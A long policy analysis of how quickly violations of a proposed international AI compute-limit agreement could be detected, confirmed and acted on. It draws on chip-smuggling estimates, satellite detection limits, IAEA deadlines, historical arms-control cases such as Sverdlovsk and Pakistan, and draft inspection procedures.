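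The limit depends heavily on its assumptions. The 2022 report put it at about 15 months if hardware and software both improved, and only two and a half months if training budgets also kept rising. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that past runs were consistent with every version of the limit except the shortest, but that the data did not support the underlying account of how researchers choose a run's length. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* adds a simpler reason, that competing companies want to release products often.

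A government running a secret programme might not care about product releases. If the treaty also slowed progress, so that *g* fell to 1.5, the formula would give an optimal run of about two and a half years. Fear of discovery and a desire to finish before anyone could respond would favour a shorter run. Commercial run lengths are therefore only a loose guide to what a violator would do. The number of chips it could get would probably matter more.

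### How many chips a violator could hide

In 2026, the AI Futures Project published a supplement on covert projects to accompany its proposed agreement. As quoted in online discussion, the supplement estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the agreement takes effect and that both governments carry out their plans competently.

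Epoch's smuggling study implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The interval therefore corresponds to roughly 20,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the violator could use them all together, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take between ten days and five months.

The stock of chips is also growing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and participants in the discussion cite a median of 1.5 million for the hidden project, without accounting for later detection. With 1.5 million, even a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take less than ten days. The AI Futures Project says it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects and that its team members had different intuitions.

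Smuggling into China gives some idea of how many chips could be diverted under controls weaker than a treaty's. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. A treaty that China joins should do better than export controls that it opposes, especially since Epoch notes that reselling restricted chips is not illegal there. The estimate also depends heavily on Epoch's assumption that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. The chips went to many buyers, so the total does not show that any one of them could have assembled a cluster of that size.

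These numbers suggest that a training run takes days, which seems hard to reconcile with another of the AI Futures Project's conclusions. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the plan, reports the group's estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

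The two figures measure different benefits. A single run produces one model above the ceiling. To overtake the rest of the world, a project would also have to carry out many experiments and more training runs, using a small fraction of the chips everyone else has. In the timing condition, *B* could be a week if the violator wants a single better model for military hacking, or many years if it wants lasting superiority.

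*B* also depends on what the agreement prohibits. If it prohibits only the training, *B* begins when the run does. If it also prohibits holding undeclared chips, *B* includes the time spent acquiring them and preparing a site. A year spent acquiring chips, followed by a 29-day run, would then give the other parties 13 months instead of one.

This would not help with chips that a state had set aside before the agreement began, which is the scenario the AI Futures Project assumes. That state would be in violation from the first day. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if inspectors can track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement starts.

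### Which sites satellites can find

Searching for hidden chips means looking for the buildings that house them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Large sites are easier to recognise mainly because they need large cooling plants.

That threshold comes from a single piece of open research. Its image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish where detection stops working. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers, but a state that deliberately hides a site makes detection harder. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could be fully confident that there were no hidden sites of 10,000 to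 100,000 H100-equivalents, although sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

A 10-megawatt detection threshold is fairly reassuring if the treaty's ceiling on training compute is high. A site just small enough to escape notice would need 289 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP and almost eight years for 10^27. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, the same site could complete a violation in three days.

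Finding a large building also does not show what happens inside it. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. A satellite image of an undeclared data center would be a first signal, but analysts would still have to find out whether it held AI chips and what the chips were doing.

### Better algorithms shorten the run

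Epoch's central estimate, a threefold improvement in algorithms each year, means that an equally capable model needs only a third of the computing a year later. The range is from 2 to 6 times. For a model that takes 145 days to train today, on 100,000 H100s and with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, this would shorten the run as follows:

| Time from now | Improvement of 2× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
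| 1 year | 72 days | 48 days | 24 days |
| 2 years | 36 days | 16 days | 4 days |
| 3 years | 18 days | 5 days | 16 hours |

A violator could instead keep the run at 145 days and use fewer chips. If the computing power needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, the run would need only 10,000 H100s after about two years and one month, and the site might then be too small for satellites to find reliably. Reaching 10,000 H100s would take a little over three years at a factor of 2 and about 15 months at a factor of 6. Newer chips would shrink the site further because they fit more computing power into less space.

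A secret project might not keep up with these rates, which come from an open, competitive industry with enormous resources for experiments. A small covert team would depend on its own discoveries and whatever it could learn from others. A treaty that restricted research could slow progress for everyone, but the slowdown would have to be large to matter, because even at the low end of Epoch's range, the time a run takes halves every year.

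A fixed ceiling would permit increasingly capable models. To prevent this, the parties would have to lower it, and a lower ceiling takes less time to break. After two years at Epoch's central rate, a ceiling equivalent to today's 10^24 FLOP would be about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A violator with 1,000 H100s could exceed it in just over three days instead of 29.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

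Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because a state that diverts nuclear material may need only days or weeks to make it into parts for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this "conversion time" to decide how quickly it should detect a diversion. Its 2001 glossary estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for material in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The 2022 edition gives the same estimates.

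The IAEA then sets a goal for how soon its inspectors should detect a diversion. In its 2001 glossary, the goal is one month for fresh material that a state could use directly in a weapon, three months for such material in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. The agency may set a longer goal in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

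The estimates of conversion time are deliberately cautious. They assume that the state already has the secret facilities it needs, has tested its methods and has built the rest of the bomb. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that the violator already has a working site, data and tested software, and only has to carry out the training run.

Even so, the goals do not guarantee a warning in time. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 10 days, and inspectors could detect the diversion about three weeks after that and still meet their one-month goal. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes a broad range of views on how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion, and on whether the agency should focus on detecting losses faster or on detecting smaller ones.

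With AI chips, how quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on how many chips they could miss. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of each nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The equivalent for chips is the number that could complete a prohibited training run between two inspections. For monthly inspections and a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, this is about 965 H100s. For a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, it is nearly a hundred times as many.

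But detection within a month only makes *S* equal to one month. If the response takes another two, it comes in time only if the run lasts longer than three months, so inspectors would have to notice the loss of about 320 H100s. If the whole delay were six years, as it was between Russia's first 9M729 tests and the public accusation, they would have to notice the loss of 13 H100s. The draft agreement with the 10^24 ceiling sets a monitoring threshold of 16 H100s, which is close to that.

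## Confirming the intelligence

A first signal is rarely enough for a government to act on. Its analysts gather evidence, test innocent explanations, and look for a second source independent of the first. They then state how confident they are, and may also have to write a version of their assessment for outsiders that does not expose their sources. This work seems to have taken three to four years for Russia's 9M729 missile.

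### Sverdlovsk, 1979: a correct suspicion

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory known as Compound 19. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but permits defensive research. The convention gives no party the right to inspect another.

The first public report came out in October 1979 in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, has collected the American files on what followed. On 15 October the CIA summarised an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths and judged the evidence insufficient. Two weeks later the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated an émigré's account with the same figures. Both agencies were probably relying on the same émigré.

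The United States already had the most useful additional evidence, but analysts had no particular reason to look for it until the rumours started. They then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. They also learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

By mid-March 1980, five months after the newspaper report, the agencies had agreed on most of an assessment. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records that the agencies considered other explanations, including a badly run vaccine programme, and found none adequate. They judged that there was a "high probability" that the facility still had an active biological warfare programme. The State Department dissented on this point, accepting that the accident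 was evidence of biological warfare stocks but not that the facility was currently producing weapons.

The Soviet Union blamed the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. Outsiders found this hard to rule out because anthrax was endemic in the region, vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones, and the city was closed to foreigners. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its evidence, and he doubted there had been an accidental release. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988, after Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States, Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax.

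Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted the truth to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 and to the public that May. Meselson then took a team to the city. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, Meselson and colleagues (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military facility, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. They concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility.

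The American agencies had been right about this for almost 12 years before the admission, though they were less reliable on the details. Early reports described an explosion and perhaps a thousand deaths, but the cause was a filter that maintenance staff had failed to replace.

Experts still disagree about how much anthrax escaped. The DIA put it at up to 10 kilograms in 1986, while Meselson estimated a gram at most. The difference matters because the 1980 assessment argued that the quantity was too large for defensive work, and therefore that the accident was evidence of a treaty violation. The best evidence of a violation came from two insiders: Yeltsin and Ken Alibek, a defector who had been deputy director of the Soviet programme.

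### Yellow rain, 1981: a charge that collapsed

In September 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin weapon in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory had reported fungal toxins on a plant sample. In February 1982 a CIA estimate described Soviet-developed toxins as the best hypothesis that fitted all the evidence, and put the number of deaths since at least 1976 in the thousands.

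Scientists examined the yellow spots under a microscope and found that they were largely pollen. The grains appeared to have passed through the guts of honeybees. Asian honeybees sometimes leave the nest in large numbers and defecate together, which produces a shower of yellow spots. Other laboratories, including one belonging to the US Army, tested further samples and could not confirm the toxins. The refugees' accounts also became less convincing in repeat interviews. These findings do not rule out chemical attacks on the refugees, but they leave little evidence for the toxin charge, which the National Security Archive describes as "unsubstantiated".

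Analysts can rule out only the innocent explanations they think of, and bee droppings were not an obvious one. More time would have helped mainly if independent scientists had used it to examine the samples before the accusation became public.

The yellow rain charge also damaged the case on Sverdlovsk, because the Reagan administration made both accusations together. According to the National Security Archive, the failure of the yellow rain evidence probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the anthrax evidence, which came from the same agencies. A false accusation can therefore lead people to reject true ones.

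### Kumchang-ri, 1998 to 1999: a suspicion that a visit removed

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea had frozen its known plutonium programme under its 1994 deal with the United States, so a hidden reactor would have been a serious violation. But the deal gave the Americans no right to enter the site. They had to negotiate a visit, and North Korea at first demanded money for it. An American team finally went in May 1999 and found a large tunnel complex but no reactor.

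The visit took days, but it came nine months after the suspicion became public. An inspection can therefore take far less time than the negotiations over whether to hold one. Nine months is also almost enough time to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s.

Even arriving late, the team at Kumchang-ri could judge whether the tunnels were suitable for a reactor. Inspectors who arrived late at a suspected AI site would learn less, because an empty hall with a heavy power supply and cooling equipment might have held AI chips the week before, or it might be intended for ordinary servers.

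### How much confidence to wait for

A second independent source is worth some delay because it can greatly increase confidence that a violation is real. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance of a violation, and each independent report is five times as likely to appear if the violation is real as if it is not. The first report raises the probability to 36%, a second to 74% and a third to 93%. If the second report only repeats the first, as may have happened with the émigré accounts of Sverdlovsk, the probability stays at 36%.

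How high it needs to be depends on what the government plans to do. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to act on a real violation. Acting is the better choice if the probability of a violation, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false public accusation would do four times as much damage as staying silent about a real violation, the government should wait until it is 80% sure. A confidential request for an inspection does much less harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. If that harm is only a quarter of the harm from staying silent about a real violation, the threshold is 20%. In the example above, the government could request an inspection after the first report but should wait for the third before making a public accusation.

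Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and governments will disagree about them. Still, the calculation suggests that a government can safely save time by taking small, reversible steps early. Lowering the standard of proof for every step would also save time, but it would produce more cases like yellow rain or Iraq in 2003.

### Inspection clocks in three texts

A right to inspect removes the kind of bargaining that delayed the visit to Kumchang-ri. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspect site in another party's territory. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the timetable. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in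 within 108 hours. Between those deadlines, the inspectors and the accused state can spend up to 72 hours at the site arguing over its perimeter.

According to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Executive Council can stop an inspection only if, within the first 12 hours, a three-quarters majority considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

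As far as the public record shows, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses using one after the 2018 attack on Douma and calls it "uncharted territory". The inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), still has a mandate to stay ready, and it reported to its members again in July 2025 in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*. But nobody knows whether a government with something to hide would keep to the inspection timetable.

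The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, requires at least 30 members of its Executive Council to vote for an inspection (CTBTO, 2023). The Council has 96 hours to decide, and the inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, wrote the draft AI agreement with the 10^24 FLOP ceiling, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article X of the draft adapts the chemical weapons procedure to AI.

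| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; apparently never used | Not in force | Proposal |
| Deadline for answering an earlier request for clarification | 10 days | 48 hours | 5 days |
| Decision to inspect | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council object | At least 30 Council votes in favour | Consensus of the Council |
| Deadline for the decision | 12 hours | 96 hours | None |
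| Can the accused vote? | No | No | Yes, if it sits on the Council |
| Deadline for arrival or access | Access within 108 hours of arrival in the country | Arrival in the country within 6 days of the request | Access within 24 hours of the decision |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors could enter the site five days after the accused state learned of the inspection, if they arrived after the minimum notice and the state used all 108 hours. Any of the three procedures could therefore interrupt a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, which takes 29 days, if the request came early and the Council agreed promptly. With 10,000 H100s, the same run takes less than three days, so only MIRI's 24-hour deadline might be short enough, and the Council would have to decide within two days of the start of training.

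The Council might never agree to an inspection. At first, its only members would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Article X would therefore work best against other countries, even though these two are the most capable of a large covert training run.

The United States and China are expected to rely partly on their own intelligence, and the draft entitles both to all the information that the agreement's technical body collects. A veto would also give the accuser some evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could make a refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, or treat it as a sign of a more serious one. The accused state would reply that it was protecting military secrets, and sometimes this would be true.

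Taking away the accused state's vote would keep it from blocking an inspection, but on a council of two, it would also leave the accuser to decide alone. The draft allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country, which would limit needless inspections but not prevent them.

As another safeguard, if the test-ban treaty's Council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend the accuser's right to request more inspections. Adding neutral members to the AI council would also help, although China and the United States might not trust the same ones.

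### What an AI inspection would have to examine

An AI agreement could not copy the chemical weapons rules on access unchanged. Those rules let the inspected state cover computers and log off its systems to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but an AI inspector would most need to see these systems. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site but not departing staff or their private cars, so somebody could carry out a model's weights on a drive in their pocket.

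MIRI's draft allows officials to search people as well as vehicles during the 24 hours before access begins. It does not mention the site's network connections, through which an operator could send the weights elsewhere, or specify how to stop the operator from deleting records in the meantime. Inspectors might still find the chips, but they could have trouble showing what the chips had been used for.

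Under the test-ban treaty, a state's request for an inspection must rest on the treaty's monitoring network, on technical information from national technical means, or on both. A report from an insider would not be enough by itself. This rule would work badly for AI, because someone who works at a hidden data center might be the only source of evidence that it exists. MIRI's draft instead requires "credible information", which would allow an insider's report but leave more room for argument about what is credible.

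### Faster confirmation at declared sites

At a declared data center, much of the evidence can exist before anyone suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors faster access to most declared facilities. They must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and get inside after a briefing of at most three hours, which takes up to 27 hours in total, compared with up to 108 at undeclared sites.

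MIRI's draft would go further by requiring American and Chinese inspectors at the data center to approve in writing any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began. If monitoring later revealed a large run that they had not approved, nobody would need to establish its purpose, an advantage the United States never had with the 9M729.

Equipment installed in advance could supply most of the records. Besides power sensors, Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. If these measurements did not match the declared work, analysts would still have to look for innocent explanations, such as a broken sensor or a software fault, but they could start with weeks of data.

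If monitoring cannot give the analysts enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to check that they stay off. This removes the violator's incentive to prolong the investigation. But a technical fault could then shut down an innocent data center, along with any hospital or business that depends on it. Frequent false alarms would give governments a reason to ignore the rule.

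Military and intelligence data centers are a weak point. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated monitoring. A government would probably not accept the agreement otherwise. But these sites would also give a government its best excuse for keeping inspectors at a distance if it wanted to train a prohibited model at a declared site.

### Faster confirmation at hidden sites

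A hidden site has no such records to check. The quickest improvement may be a legal one, because MIRI's draft makes it a violation to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site, whatever the chips are doing. Inspectors would only have to find and count the chips. Proving that the chips had been used to train a prohibited model could take much longer, especially if the operator had wiped the machines.

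An international chip register would help analysts decide whether a suspicious building was worth inspecting. If 5,000 new chips disappeared on the way to a declared data center, and satellites showed an unexplained building with enough power for them, analysts would have evidence from two independent sources. The register would not show where the missing chips had gone, and it would be weakest for chips made before tracking began.

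Inspectors would also have to account for chips reported as broken. Suppose a country has a million H100s and reports each year that 1% have failed and been scrapped. If nobody checks the scrap, the country could keep 10,000 working chips, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about three days. Inspectors would need to see the failed chips or watch their destruction, which costs money but is cheaper than searching for them later.

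Whistleblowers can identify the building and its purpose. Under MIRI's draft, countries would offer them asylum, protect their families and provide secure ways to report. But the chance that somebody comes forward depends on how many people know and for how long. If 100 people know about a project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, the chance of at least one report is 63% over a year but 8% over a month. Insiders are therefore more likely to expose the long preparation of a secret site than a short training run there.

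Whistleblowers' reports would still need checking. Much of the early evidence on Sverdlovsk was second-hand, and some of the details were wrong. A rival government could also send a false whistleblower to get its inspectors into a sensitive site. Comparing a report with satellite images or chip records would make it easier to check without exposing the source.

Standing inspection teams would save much time only if the agreement already settled who could send them and what they could examine. A trained team with its equipment packed can leave within hours, which matters if the run lasts only days. But at Kumchang-ri, negotiations caused most of the delay, and a faster team would still have waited months for them to finish.

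### What exists in 2026

Tools that depend on people are the closest to being usable. Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but could not say how effective these would be. Technical tools seem stronger in theory, but a determined state could probably get around them until researchers solve several security problems.

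| Tool | Use at declared sites | Use at hidden sites | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Shows which chips should be present | Shows how many are missing | No international register exists |
| Network taps and sensors | Check declared work against measurements | None | Some suitable parts may exist; not yet secure against a state |
| Security features inside chips | Record what the chips have done | Little, unless inspectors recover the chips | Some are common already; not yet reliable for verification |
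| Whistleblowers and interviews | Reveal false declarations | Can reveal the site and its purpose | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Provides an independent check | Can help to find the site | In use |
| Standing inspection team | Resolves discrepancies | Checks a suspected location | Exists for chemical weapons; none for AI |

MIRI's 2025 draft estimated that chip features able to resist a competent state would take another two to five years to develop, making 2027 the earliest date. Less secure versions might be possible within months. Fitting them to existing chips could take one to two years, provided the chips were already registered.

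Even the finished tools might not suit the shortest runs. Baker and colleagues studied only rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A violator that needs 10,000 chips for three days falls outside that range, and the monitoring would have to raise an alarm before the run ended.

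## Reaching agreement inside a government

Even when a government's intelligence agencies are sure what happened, its lawyers must still judge whether it broke the agreement, and its political leaders must judge whether saying so would serve their other aims. In the 9M729 case, American officials had apparently concluded by late 2011 that Russia's tests were illegal, but they did not publish the finding until July 2014.

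### Why clear facts may not produce a finding

In 1983 US senators James McClure and Joseph Biden disagreed about whether Soviet missile tests broke the SALT II agreement, which the United States had signed but never ratified. The agreement let each side develop one new type of intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union was testing two. McClure called this a violation, but Biden said McClure was wrong.

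The treaty's text supported Biden. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from those of older missiles by more than 5%, but no one could call the difference a violation until after the twelfth test. The Soviet Union had carried out three. But the second missile's throw-weight differed by more than 200%, and nine more tests were not going to bring that within the 5% limit.

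A third senator, Malcolm Wallop, thought both men were missing the military threat. His article, which the White House passed to President Reagan, is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Building on Iklé, Wallop gave three reasons why elected leaders avoid declaring violations. If the violator admits nothing, they doubt that their evidence will convince the public. Many have staked their reputations on the agreement. A leader who declares a violation also has to propose a policy to make up for the violation. Wallop distrusted arms control, but these reasons would apply to its supporters too.

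The rule for acting on uncertain evidence can take such costs into account. As before, *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to act on a real violation. Let *C* be what the government loses elsewhere by making a finding, whether or not the charge is true. Acting is then the better choice only if

*p* > (*F* + *C*) / (*F* + *M*).

With *F* at a quarter of *M*, the threshold was 20%. It rises to 60% if *C* is half of *M*, and to 100% if *C* equals *M*, in which case further evidence will not change the decision.

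### How the United States makes a compliance finding

Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the president to report to Congress by 15 April each year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The secretary of state prepares the report and needs the agreement of the director of national intelligence. The secretary must also consult the secretaries of defense and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but they have no veto. If the president misses the deadline, the intelligence director must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June.

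Until 1999 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) prepared the US report on arms control compliance and only had to consult the intelligence director. The State Department, which has to maintain relations with the accused country, then took over the drafting, and the intelligence director gained more say.

Officials can choose between two levels of judgement in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). A "violation" means the United States has determined that a state acted contrary to its obligations. A "compliance concern" means officials have reason to suspect a violation but cannot yet settle the facts or the law. Some findings appear only in secret annexes.

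A concern can stay open for years. The 2025 edition concludes that the evidence does not show that Burma violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2024, but it repeats a concern about Burma's past nuclear work and refers readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions.

An annual report would be far too slow for a covert training run. The 2025 edition mainly covers events in 2024. A run of 10^24 FLOP that began on 1,000 H100s on 1 January 2024 would have ended that month, more than 14 months before the report was due.

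Congress created a faster route in December 2014, five months after the 9M729 finding. A secretary of defense who has good reason to suspect a threatening breach that the latest report does not cover must notify the president. Under the law's text on GovInfo, the president must then "promptly" refer the case to the secretary of state, who arranges a review by the agencies and sends Congress the result within 60 days.

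The 60 days begin only with the president's referral, and the law does not define "promptly". A 2017 law on the INF Treaty left a similar gap. It gave the intelligence director 15 days to tell Congress about a Russian missile after determining that it was prohibited. Under both laws, the deadline did not start until officials had reached a decision.

### Pakistan, 1985 to 1990

American certifications about Pakistan's nuclear programme show what a government may do when it has strong reasons not to make a finding. Pakistan had not joined the NPT and was not breaking it. The question was whether US law required the president to stop American aid. Three laws applied:

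| Law | What stopped the aid | What Reagan did |
|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment, 1976 | A country outside the NPT was enriching uranium for weapons | Obtained a waiver from Congress after taking office in 1981; waived it again in January 1988 |
| Solarz amendment, 1985 | A government or its agents tried to obtain material for a nuclear weapon illegally from the United States | Applied it and waived it in January 1988 |
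| Pressler amendment, 1985 | The president did not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one | Certified in 1986, 1987 and 1988 |

The Reagan administration wanted to continue aid to Pakistan because Pakistan was channelling American support to the fighters resisting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The administration had known about Pakistan's nuclear programme for years. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that a declassified State Department memo from June 1983 described an active weapons project. Reagan nevertheless certified in October 1986 that Pakistan had no nuclear device. *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a press report in the CIA's files, contrasted his certification with intelligence that Pakistan had recently made dramatic progress towards a weapon.

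In July 1987 US customs agents caught Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani national, trying to buy a special steel used in uranium centrifuges. He had offered a bribe for the export licence. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) collects the memos in which officials then argued over the Solarz amendment.

By 16 July an ACDA lawyer, Norman Wulf, had reviewed the amendment's main conditions and found a good case that each was met: the steel was for making nuclear weapons and would contribute significantly to making them, Pervez was working for his government, and he had attempted an illegal export. State Department lawyers wanted more evidence, including tape recordings and documents that the Canadian authorities had seized. They also argued that the president might wait for the trial, because acting sooner could prejudice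 it. The amendment's author, Representative Stephen Solarz, replied that Congress had meant the president to act on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a violation was more likely than not.

These were reasonable legal questions, but ACDA's director, Kenneth Adelman, feared that the lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the amendment. In its talking points for Congress, the State Department warned against a "hasty reaction", which might weaken Reagan in talks with the Soviet Union about Afghanistan. About two days later, the department's nuclear experts drafted a message telling other governments that the steel was probably meant for Pakistan's centrifuges.

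In August a senior American diplomat, Michael Armacost, told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, that Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90%, although Zia had promised Reagan a limit of 5%. Zia replied that the Americans would have to accept his word.

On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez. The same day, Reagan again certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device (*Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, 1987). Twelve days later, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that Pakistan's purchasing network could not exist without government "approval, protection, and funding".

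In January 1988 Reagan applied the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it. *White House Statement on the Continuation of Military Aid to Pakistan* (1988) argued that a cutoff would harm American strategic interests and probably fail to restrain Pakistan. The government had taken six months to make a finding that ACDA had thought justified within days, and because of the waiver, the finding did not stop the aid. Reagan gave the Pressler certification again that November, in a memorandum with the same title and wording as before (1988).

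Whether the certifications were false depends partly on what "possess" means. A country can have enriched uranium, a design and most of the parts without having assembled a bomb. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* argues that the amendment therefore favoured continued aid. The Los Angeles Times called the aid an apparent violation of the law, but the 1983 memo proves only that Pakistan had a weapons project. The second part of the certification is harder to defend, because Pakistan enriched uranium beyond 90% while it was receiving aid. Reagan could have made the untestable claim that Pakistan would have moved faster without the aid.

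Officials also had a reason not to learn too much, because they feared that Pakistan might tell them the "truth" and so make certification impossible, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

In 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device, and the aid stopped. Five years later, 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered (Congressional Record, 1995). Soviet troops had left Afghanistan by 1990, so cutting off aid did less harm to US interests. Wulf had predicted in December 1987 that Washington could not sustain the relationship after the war without real nuclear restraint from Pakistan. New intelligence may also have contributed to the cutoff, and the two causes are hard to separate.

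The cutoff came too late to prevent the programme from succeeding. According to a summary in NonPro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), Pakistani officials later told an American envoy that they had stopped producing highly enriched uranium but that domestic politics prevented them from destroying their existing bomb cores.

### Two readings of the delay

Critics see delays like this as reluctance to face violations. In *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Spring and Dodge (2012) argued that the State Department had a culture of tolerating violations. Russia openly stopped implementing a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, so uncertainty about the facts cannot explain why the United States took four years to respond. But Spring and Dodge also wrote that the findings in the 2012 compliance report might be vague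 because American satellites and sensors were too poor to support firm ones.

The US State Department defended slow judgements in its 2020 compliance report. It said a judgement "may take significant time" because many disputes depend on how to interpret a text, much of the evidence is highly classified, and some states hide their activities well. Some observers worry more about haste. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the report for assigning blame on little evidence.

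Both readings fit parts of the Pervez case. Legal caution can explain some of the wait between July and December, when evidence was still coming in, but not the January waiver, which came after the conviction. The White House did not claim that legal caution was the reason for the waiver.

Political interests can also prompt an accusation. Hansler and Atwood (2026) report in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* that an American under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, accused China in February 2026 of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, more than five and a half years earlier. He spoke the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired, while the administration was seeking a new one that would include China.

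The head of the test-ban organization, Rob Floyd, said its sensors had recorded nothing like a nuclear test that day. The sensors detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and DiNanno also accused China of muffling its tests, so both men could be right. It is not publicly known when American analysts reached their conclusion, so the gap could reflect slow analysis, secrecy or a wait for a useful moment.

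### What could shorten this stage for AI

There is no AI treaty to learn from, but the Pakistan case suggests which measures would save time and which of those would still work under a leader who preferred delay.

The parties, or each government for itself, could set the standard of evidence in advance. In 1987 officials spent weeks arguing over how much proof the Solarz amendment required, and a written standard would have settled the question. A standard for AI should rest on things that inspectors can count, such as undeclared chips. However, a violator can also read the standard and stay just below it, as Pakistan could by leaving a bomb unassembled. A reluctant leader can also avoid asking for the evidence. Sending monitoring results automatically to several agencies would make this harder.

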